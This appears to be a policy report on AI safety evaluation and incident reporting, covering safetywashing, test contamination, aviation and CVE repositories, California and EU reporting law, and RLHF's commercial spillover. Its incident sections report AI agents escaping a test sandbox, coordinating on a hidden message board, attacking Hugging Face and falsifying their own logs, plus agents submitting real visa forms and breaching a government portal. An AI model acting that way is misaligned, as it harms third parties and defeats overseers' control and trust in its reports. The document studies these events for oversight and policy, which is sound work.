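Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use, though companies hold most of those records. They can also find and suppress the internal activity that accompanies a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some tests the model then behaved worse. Public testers would need access to a model's internals to do the same, so more test questions would not solve the problem.

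### Safety scores that track general capability

A test with clean data and sound marking can still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether popular safety tests measure safety or only how capable a model is. If bigger models get higher "safety" scores just because they are bigger, a company can present ordinary progress as safety progress. The paper calls this safetywashing.

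They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was a weighted average of its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They chose the weights to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for 71% of it. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and zero no relation. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%.

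| Test set | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people like | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33% |
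| GCG | Resistance to computer-generated attacks on safeguards | −28% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests were closely correlated with capability. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they did not behave better in games, and they were more likely to flatter users. A government that rewarded high scores on ETHICS or TruthfulQA would mostly reward larger models. That would repeat the pattern that narrowed AI research, because developers could raise their scores by using more compute.

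The way a test is scored can create the problem. Researchers want a model to be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. In a simple version, a model that always claims 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time scores 0.14, while a perfectly calibrated model that always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. The overconfident model scores better because it is more accurate. Across the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

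Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. This takes little work and a public funder could require it, but the correlations are imprecise when few models are tested. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40%, their limit for "low", is compatible with a true value from about 2% to 68%. Several of the models also came from the same families, so the sample was effectively smaller.

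A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. If researchers apply two safety methods to the same model, differences in capability between models cannot explain the result. Ren and colleagues accept this but think that people rarely follow rules about proper use once a test becomes popular. They cite Google DeepMind's use of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

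"Safetywashing" goes too far in concluding that alignment theory is counterproductive. The alignment tests it examined, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, measure which answers people prefer. They provide little evidence about whether a model secretly pursues a different goal, which is the subject of much of that theory. A better conclusion is that these tests should not be called alignment tests.

Later work supports the main finding. In 2025 Ren and others released MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers when asked neutrally. Larger models were more factually accurate but not more honest, so MASK separated accuracy from honesty, which TruthfulQA had mixed.

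Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem. Bigger models look less safe on WMDP because they know more, so a company cannot improve its score by scaling, but the score still mostly measures capability. *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of OpenAI's biology tests. It adds that some large jumps in scores probably came from OpenAI counting refusals as successes, which the company does to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. As a result, a model that refuses more can appear more dangerous.

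### Open, hidden or renewed?

The failures require different kinds of test set. Organizers publish every item of an open test but only the scores from a hidden test. They replace the items of a renewed test on a schedule and can publish the old ones.

| | Open | Hidden | Regularly renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of contamination | High | Low if the holder controls access | Low for new items |
| Can outsiders check the items? | Yes | No | Yes, after retirement |
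| Useful for developing new methods? | Yes | Only through scores | Yes, with retired items |
| Cost over time | Low | Medium | High |
| Example | SWE-bench Verified | The hidden half of AILuminate | TREC |

Open tests have a better record than theory would predict. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* notes that statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, while machine learning researchers put it on the internet and still made progress. One reason is that contamination and overuse can inflate every model's score without changing the ranking much. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of the image test ImageNet in 2019, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original but ranked in much the same order. This is more reassuring for a researcher comparing two methods than for a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough, because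 the regulator's decision depends on the score itself.

Hidden tests are better for regulators, but their reliability depends on who holds them. OpenAI funded the original FrontierMath and could see most of its problems. Epoch AI, which made the test, did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. Even a trustworthy holder reveals the questions to the developer when it tests a closed model, because the questions pass through the developer's computers. The holder therefore needs either a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the questions or a secure facility where it can run the model.

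Governments are well placed to run hidden tests because they don't sell AI models, they can handle weapons questions that would be dangerous to publish, and some can require companies to cooperate. But they are not always neutral between countries. When the American centre reported in 2025 that China's DeepSeek models were weaker and less secure than American ones, the commerce secretary presented the result as proof of American dominance. Testers from several countries could hold a test jointly, which would make its results harder to dismiss as propaganda.

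Public money would probably add most by funding new versions of tests. Universities gain little prestige from writing the fifth version of a test, and each company would rather that another paid for it. Each year, a government could score new models on hidden items, then publish those items the following year so that outsiders could look for errors and researchers could use them to develop methods. CASP, the protein contest, gets new answers free from laboratories, but a safety test would need people to write them. The staff would also need to be able to abandon a test as soon as it stops working. A permanent team with a budget for several years could start on the next version while the current one is still useful.

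## Incident repositories: aviation, software flaws and AI

Incident reports can reveal what goes wrong in situations that the designers of a test set did not anticipate, including harm to people who never chose to use an AI system. Aviation and software security have had large public repositories for decades, and their history shows what such collections achieve and how they fail.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

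On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the job went to NASA, the space agency, which has no power over them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way ever since:

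1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something that went wrong or nearly did.
2. Experienced analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read the account and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. If they find an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. It cannot order them to act.
4. NASA sends back the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the date, as proof of filing.
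5. Anonymous accounts go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter retells the most instructive ones.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except over accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on record, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot needs a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who strays into closed airspace therefore has a selfish reason to report it promptly.

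NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year, and its alerts have led to corrected charts and clearer airport markings. It is harder to establish whether the system has reduced accidents. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but in the same period airlines also improved crew training and adopted devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or other aircraft. Every American pilot could file reports from the start, so there is no comparison group.

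The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Kolomiiets (2026), in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, cites a study of American airlines in which past accidents helped to predict later voluntary reports. If people report more after a crash, a rise in reports may reflect alarm rather than danger. Kolomiiets also cites interviews in which pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage suppresses reports, so a confidential scheme has to earn trust in each country separately.

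A repository can also hold a warning that nobody acts on. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. American accident investigators then found, in data already on file, 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. An analyst with the time to look for the pattern, and an agency willing to move the helicopter route, might have prevented the collision, whereas more reports would not have.

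### A public list of software flaws

Software security relies on a list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Since 1999, each publicly known flaw has received a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in a widely used logging program. The nonprofit MITRE runs the list with US government funding, and hundreds of companies and other organisations assign numbers. NIST copies the entries into its National Vulnerability Database and adds a severity score, the type of flaw and the affected products. Security software can then check a company's computers against the list.

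The evidence for this list is better than for most repositories. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure of a flaw made its vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Attackers can also learn about the flaw from the disclosure, so researchers usually warn the vendor some weeks before they publish.

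The list's weak point is the work done after a flaw is reported. In February 2024 NIST sharply cut the number of entries it analysed, and by September more than 18,000 were waiting. It hired a contractor but missed its own deadline for clearing them. In April 2025 it stopped giving priority to flaws from before 2018. That month MITRE warned that its government contract to run the list, which most of the world's security teams depend on, would expire the next day. The government extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Several members of the CVE board responded by announcing a foundation to make the list less dependent on one government.

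The volume then more than doubled. By mid-November 2026 the list had gained over 100,000 entries for the year, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become good at finding flaws. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, or roughly 1,400 of those entries, but analysts have to identify which ones. If each entry took half an hour to analyse, getting through 100,000 in ten and a half months would take about 20 people working eight hours a day, every day. A repository for AI incidents is likely to face the same problem, because AI agents can write incident reports too.

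The CVE model would carry over only partly to AI. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a program, anyone with the program can reproduce it, and the vendor can usually fix it by changing a few lines. A language model might give dangerous advice once in 5,000 conversations, more often in long ones, and differently after each update. A repository could assign that failure an identifier, but it would be hard to tell when the developer had fixed it.

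### Two collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone. Human editors check each submission and group reports about the same event. In one entry from September 2026, an AI note-taking program falsely recorded that an Australian patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The database depends on a small number of enthusiasts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932.

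The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor.

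The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit reported a year after a death can appear as a new incident. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that the OECD found six times as many harms. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches, but only three were left after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

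Both collections draw on public reports, mostly news, whereas in the aviation system the people who made the mistake describe it themselves. Near misses are especially scarce in both collections. For example, an engineer who stops an AI agent from deleting a customer database has no reason to contact a journalist.

### Six filters between a harm and its record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public database. An example of such a harm would be a bank's AI system wrongly refusing loans to people from one district.

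| Filter | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices that the refusals are unusual |
| Attribution | They realise that an AI system caused them |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down and the record survives |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report |
| Scope | The case fits the database's definition of an incident |

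If half of the cases reaching each of the six filters pass it, the share that reaches the database is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%, so 1,000 harms produce about 16 entries. The one-half is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real shares, but moderate losses at each stage compound into a very large total loss.

The filters also make the database unrepresentative, because some harms pass them much more easily than others. A robotaxi that hits a pedestrian in San Francisco might have a 90% chance of passing each filter and a 53% chance of passing them all. The loan refusals might have a 30% chance of passing each and a 0.07% chance of passing them all. If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would contain about 700 crashes for every case of unfair lending, and a government that set research priorities by counting entries would spend its money on robotaxis.

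The filters can also shift over time. If newspapers become more interested in AI and the share of cases that pass the disclosure stage rises from 50% to 75%, the database gains 50% more entries even though AI has not become more dangerous. Kolomiiets cites a study that found such a shift in aviation, where news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer.

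### Why a count is not a rate

Even a complete list of harms would not show whether AI systems are becoming safer, because the number of harms also depends on how much people use them:

entries = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

If the number of entries in an AI incident database doubles, the cause could be more use of AI, more incidents per use, or more reporting of incidents. Aviation statisticians can calculate the risk of death per boarding because passengers are counted, but hardly anyone outside the AI companies knows how many conversations or agent tasks take place.

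Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill the gap for one harm by estimating how many American conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging the user or failing to discourage them. They estimated use from published user numbers and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's own tests of successive models.

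| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.56 times |

On these estimates, the average conversation became safer, but total harm grew because use tripled. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude instead that chatbots had become far more dangerous.

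The estimates are rough. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations, so 60 bad responses in 100 is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation also applies ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, which may behave worse. Allowing for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues put a 59% probability on their conclusion that use rose while harm per use did not, and 10% on both rising. The remaining 32% covers results too close to classify.

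The method works badly for crime because attackers don't report how often they try, so it could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. The most useful thing a government could add to the existing databases may therefore be usage figures, which only companies hold, rather than more incidents.

### What researchers have learned from the records

Incident records are better at showing what kinds of harm occur than how often. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor, and assigns each one main failure, such as misuse, weak governance or an unreliable model. Harm occurred more often alongside misuse, weak governance and systems unsuited to the setting than alongside defects in the model.

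In one case an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The detector's error was ordinary, but it became serious because the procedure did not require anyone to check the image before the police responded. A better test set might have reduced such errors, but it would not have changed the procedure.

The finding is provisional. Two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, scoring 0.67 when firm conclusions usually require 0.8. Journalists also report misuse more readily than technical faults, because they can see what a user did but not why a model failed. Despite its title, the study counts incidents without comparing them with the systems' benchmark scores.

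*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI systems cause. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers matched 1,901 incidents to company filings from before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

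Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large. For example, Alphabet had warned about harmful output before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but it had not warned about the kind of damage that a change to Google's search algorithm did to independent Turkish news sites. The real coverage is probably lower, because a general sentence about AI errors could count as disclosure. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

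Disclosure can change behaviour when the right people read it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite AI companies that reduced differences in their systems' error rates between groups of people after outside auditors published those differences. In both cases the disclosure identified the company and the specific problem, and an anonymous database entry would probably not have had the same effect.

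### Has a repository changed alignment research?

There is no clear example of an alignment method that began with an entry in a public incident database. Researchers have used the databases to classify harms and to argue for regulation. Both uses are helpful, but alignment researchers need to know why a model did something, and the entries rarely contain enough evidence to determine that.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into how developers built it, the situation it was in, and errors in its reasoning. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. Its training may have taught it to follow any instruction it reads, a web page may have contained a malicious instruction, or it may have misunderstood the request. To find out which happened, an investigator needs the agent's activity log, its written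 reasoning, and information about its training and tools. News reports contain almost none of this, and companies consider much of it confidential.

Even a developer with all the records may struggle to find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. The company suspected a combination of training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. An incident database could record the flattery, but only OpenAI could investigate whether that combination caused it.

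The most valuable repository for alignment would consist mainly of investigations with logs attached, rather than news headlines. Some logs would have to stay private because they can reveal personal data or ways to misuse a model. A government could keep these in a secure facility for approved researchers and publish the findings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best test of this idea so far came in July 2026, when AI agents escaped an isolated test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's test.

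OpenAI published an account and let outside researchers investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were looking for the test's answers. METR's investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

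That difference matters for alignment. If the agents wanted the answers, a developer could remove the temptation by guarding the answers better. But if they wanted to know what would earn a high score, the problem probably lies in what training rewarded, and it could appear in tasks without an answer key. The message board also suggests that testers who examine agents one at a time can miss what they do as a group.

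The investigation also led other developers to search their own records, where they found similar incidents they had not previously noticed or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). After the break-in, OpenAI built its new test of whether models exceed their permissions. This is the clearest case of an incident report influencing safety work, and it came from a detailed investigation of a single event that was already public.

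OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. The public therefore learned very little about the company's decisions, though it learned a good deal about why the agents acted as they did.

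### Why the law did not require a report

SB 53, the law that also contains the plan for California's CalCompute cluster, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. At a hearing in August 2026, an official from that office said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold".

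The threshold is high because most categories require actual harm. A loss of control counts if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can count without an injury, but only if the deception substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe and occurs outside certain safety tests. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories to cases that cause harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The same rule in aviation would not have covered the United crew's near miss with the mountain.

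Reports under SB 53 are confidential. They are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on a discussion forum. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES will begin publishing anonymised annual summaries by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026).

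Those summaries may contain very little. Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition in SB 53 or in similar laws that take effect in New York and Illinois in 2027. Anonymity is also harder to preserve than in aviation. An account of a missed radio call could come from almost any of the hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States, but the country has so few frontier developers that a summary mentioning agents attacking a model-sharing platform would immediately identify one. The office would have to leave out details that other developers could learn from, or accept that readers will guess the company.

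European law goes further in principle. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the break-in, but the office judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it, since nobody died and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The law also does not require anyone to publish or combine the reports.

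| Rules | Deadline | What counts | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | New York has no duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay | Serious incidents, with a disputed boundary | No duty to publish reports |
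| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | Companies choose what to share |

### The federal definition of a near miss

The US government's guidance comes closest to the aviation model in what it covers. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around the limits its operator set. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", the present administration's name for it.) The definition, which the Hugging Face break-in would easily meet, includes incidents that harm nobody outside the company and incidents that happen during training or testing.

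If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, that does not count as a control incident, because someone instructed the agent. This exclusion makes the category more useful for alignment research, since it separates models that disobey from those that follow an attacker's instructions. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

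*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the definition with a case from Anthropic's testing of a model. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, so the harm was slight, but the same behaviour with a bank's payment form could be costly.

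Under the voluntary guidance, companies should keep logs that agents cannot alter, find the root cause of each incident, notify the government and share information publicly. Recent disclosures have often been slow. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not notice until late September. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped the police, but better monitoring might have.

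### Candour and lawsuits

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) makes seven recommendations for changing the reporting laws. Its main example is the Hugging Face case, and most of the recommendations correspond to something that went wrong there.

| Recommendation | Relevance to the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May |
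| Cover training, testing and internal use | The agents were taking a test |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI set the limits of the investigation |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs |
| Try legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI faced legal consequences after it disclosed the attack |
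| Require plans to fix failures, and share the lessons | Other developers had similar incidents they had not noticed |

The sixth recommendation is the most disputed. Hoefer points out that a candid report describes what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is the information a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. The worry is realistic. California's attorney general investigated the break-in, and in November the state sued OpenAI, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). After such a suit, a lawyer at another AI company could reasonably advise its engineers to write less down.

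*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the policy research group IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. This protection could deprive victims of evidence. If a company reported a near miss in May and a similar failure harmed someone in July, the May report would show that the company knew of the risk.

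Aviation offers a workable compromise. The FAA cannot use a pilot's confidential report, but it can use radar records and witnesses, and accidents get no protection. An AI law could bar courts from using the report while requiring the company to keep the underlying logs, which a victim's lawyers could still demand. Protection would cover near misses but not incidents that harmed someone outside the company. This gives up little, because a near miss has no victim to compensate and incidents with victims often become public anyway, as when Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did.

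Offering legal protection in exchange for incident reports would probably work less well for companies than for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake avoids a suspension and may be on board the next time the same hazard appears. A report could still embarrass a company that had legal protection, so voluntary reporting alone would probably produce too few reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reporting. A law could require companies to report serious control incidents and protect them when they report others voluntarily. It could also accept confidential reports from individual engineers, who resemble pilots more closely than their employers do.

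Who operates the repository matters as much as the legal terms. Companies will be cautious with a body that can fine them or share their reports with prosecutors. NIST could plausibly fill NASA's role, because it has technical staff and does not regulate AI companies. It is already planning work on sharing incident information, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). But it also runs the vulnerability database that fell 18,000 entries behind, so it would need a budget for analysts that grows with the number of reports.

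## Evidence on harms: faster capabilities, misuse and dependence on funders

High test scores can give false assurance, and resources meant for safety research can also do harm in other ways. The research may make AI systems more capable, criminals may use the data, and researchers may come to depend on a government or company that later withdraws its support or prefers certain results. Most of the documented cases come from company research and other sciences, because public programmes for AI safety are still young.

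### How a safety method became ChatGPT

The best-documented case of safety research advancing AI capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements. It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, but a person can easily say which of two attempts looks better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the method could work for complex tasks. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and were partly motivated by concern about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values.

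In their method, a system attempts a task and a person compares pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score. If clips A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If one clip scores one point higher than another, the person should prefer it 73% of the time. The system practises to raise its predicted score, the person compares some of the new attempts, and the cycle repeats. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about an hour of this feedback.

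OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and rank answers from versions of GPT-3. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the information provided.

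Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was a better investment than larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers cared about. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in data collection. Analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Microsoft and Google were soon racing to release their own chatbots.

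### Did human feedback help or hurt safety?

Christiano has since defended the work. He thinks researchers can learn more about hard problems, such as models that mislead their evaluators, after they have built the simple solution and seen where it fails. Several more ambitious alignment proposals need the same components. He also thinks companies would have developed the method anyway once it became profitable, and he guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

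Critics within the safety community reply that human feedback removed an obstacle to selling chatbots, whose offensive answers had often embarrassed the companies that made them. They argue that ChatGPT's success then attracted billions of dollars and drew less cautious companies into the race. One critic guessed that ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, while Christiano put the effect of its release at one to four weeks. Much of the disagreement is about why people liked ChatGPT. Christiano gives more credit to the free chat window and the stronger underlying model than to the final training.

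Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users in February 2023. Outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, which would suggest that companies needed the method. But poor training data could also explain the behaviour, and Microsoft did not publish enough to determine the cause.

Even a few weeks can matter, because in the race model 2% spillover left safety research only a few weeks ahead. OpenAI's own measurements show that the method had commercial value, as the critics say. Christiano can point out that developers across the industry adopted it, which is true of few alignment methods. Both facts are explained by developers' greater readiness to adopt a safety method when it improves their products. A funder who wants adoption should therefore expect some spillover.

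### Rules that could limit spillover

Companies paid for the research in this case, so no public funder could have prevented it. The case is still a useful test of the rules that funders have tried or proposed, because the 2017 paper looked like a safety project and later had large commercial effects.

The simplest rule excludes certain topics. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for proposals, stated that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency, and it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by raising scores on standard tasks. This rule would have allowed the 2017 paper, which was about communicating goals to machines. It might also have allowed a study of how models work, even if the study later proved more useful to developers than to safety researchers.

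The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI agents and people can cooperate, says in *Research Grants 2025* that it is unlikely to fund work aimed at commercially valuable results, because such work can usually find money elsewhere. This helps prevent grants from crowding out private funding and from speeding up AI capabilities. But commercial value can be hard to foresee, and few reviewers in 2017 would have expected a product to come from training a simulated robot to do a backflip.

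Other funders judge projects one by one. According to *Compute Cluster* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), applicants who want to use its cluster for topics outside safety must justify their work's effect on safety. For a time, new outside users also needed a safety grant from the charity Schmidt Sciences. Requiring another funder's grant lets CAIS avoid a second review, but one funder's mistake then also determines who gets the other's resources.

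*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that a fund pay only for projects whose results have a correlation with general capability below a numerical limit, measured as in "Safetywashing". The limit would be looser if dangerous AI were far away and tighter if much safety work remained. The proposal is theoretical, and it would be hard to apply because funders choose projects before there are any results to correlate.

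OpenAI tried delaying the release of the largest version of its language model GPT-2, with modest effect. It withheld the model in February 2019 for fear of misuse. By August, two graduate students had trained a similar model with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and OpenAI released its own in November.

| Rule | Would it have stopped the 2017 paper? | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude capability topics | No, its subject was safety | Unmeasured |
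| Exclude commercially valuable work | Probably not, as its value was unclear | Unmeasured |
| Review each project | Only if reviewers had foreseen chatbots | Some papers useful for capability still passed at the Center for AI Safety |
| Limit correlation with capability | Perhaps, but only after later results | Untried |
| Delay release | No, and OpenAI could still have used the method itself | Outsiders copied GPT-2 within six months |

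Reviewing finished projects might work better than predicting their effects. A funder could check whether capability research cites the projects it supported, and change the topics it funds accordingly. This would be too late to prevent the first spillover but in time to avoid funding the next one.

### The Genesis Mission

Governments also run much larger AI programmes whose declared aim is acceleration. The US Department of Energy leads the American one, the Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025. It aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Its shared platform supplies data, compute and AI tools, as the proposals for AI safety would, but for a different purpose.

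The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies, worth well over 100 times the £27 million in the Alignment Project. It lists 18 scientific challenges, from childhood cancer to nuclear forensics, but not AI safety. Companies and other partners pledged another $800 million, according to the Department of Energy.

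By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects. The Department of Energy announced 12 of the larger ones, worth $159 million in total (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One will simulate a fusion machine, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

Supporters can fairly say that the mission uses AI to speed up science and does little to speed up AI itself. For example, a better fusion simulation doesn't make a chatbot more capable. The clearest exception is the microelectronics challenge, which seeks far more efficient chips, partly for AI computing. Such chips would make computing cheaper for all AI developers, including careless ones.

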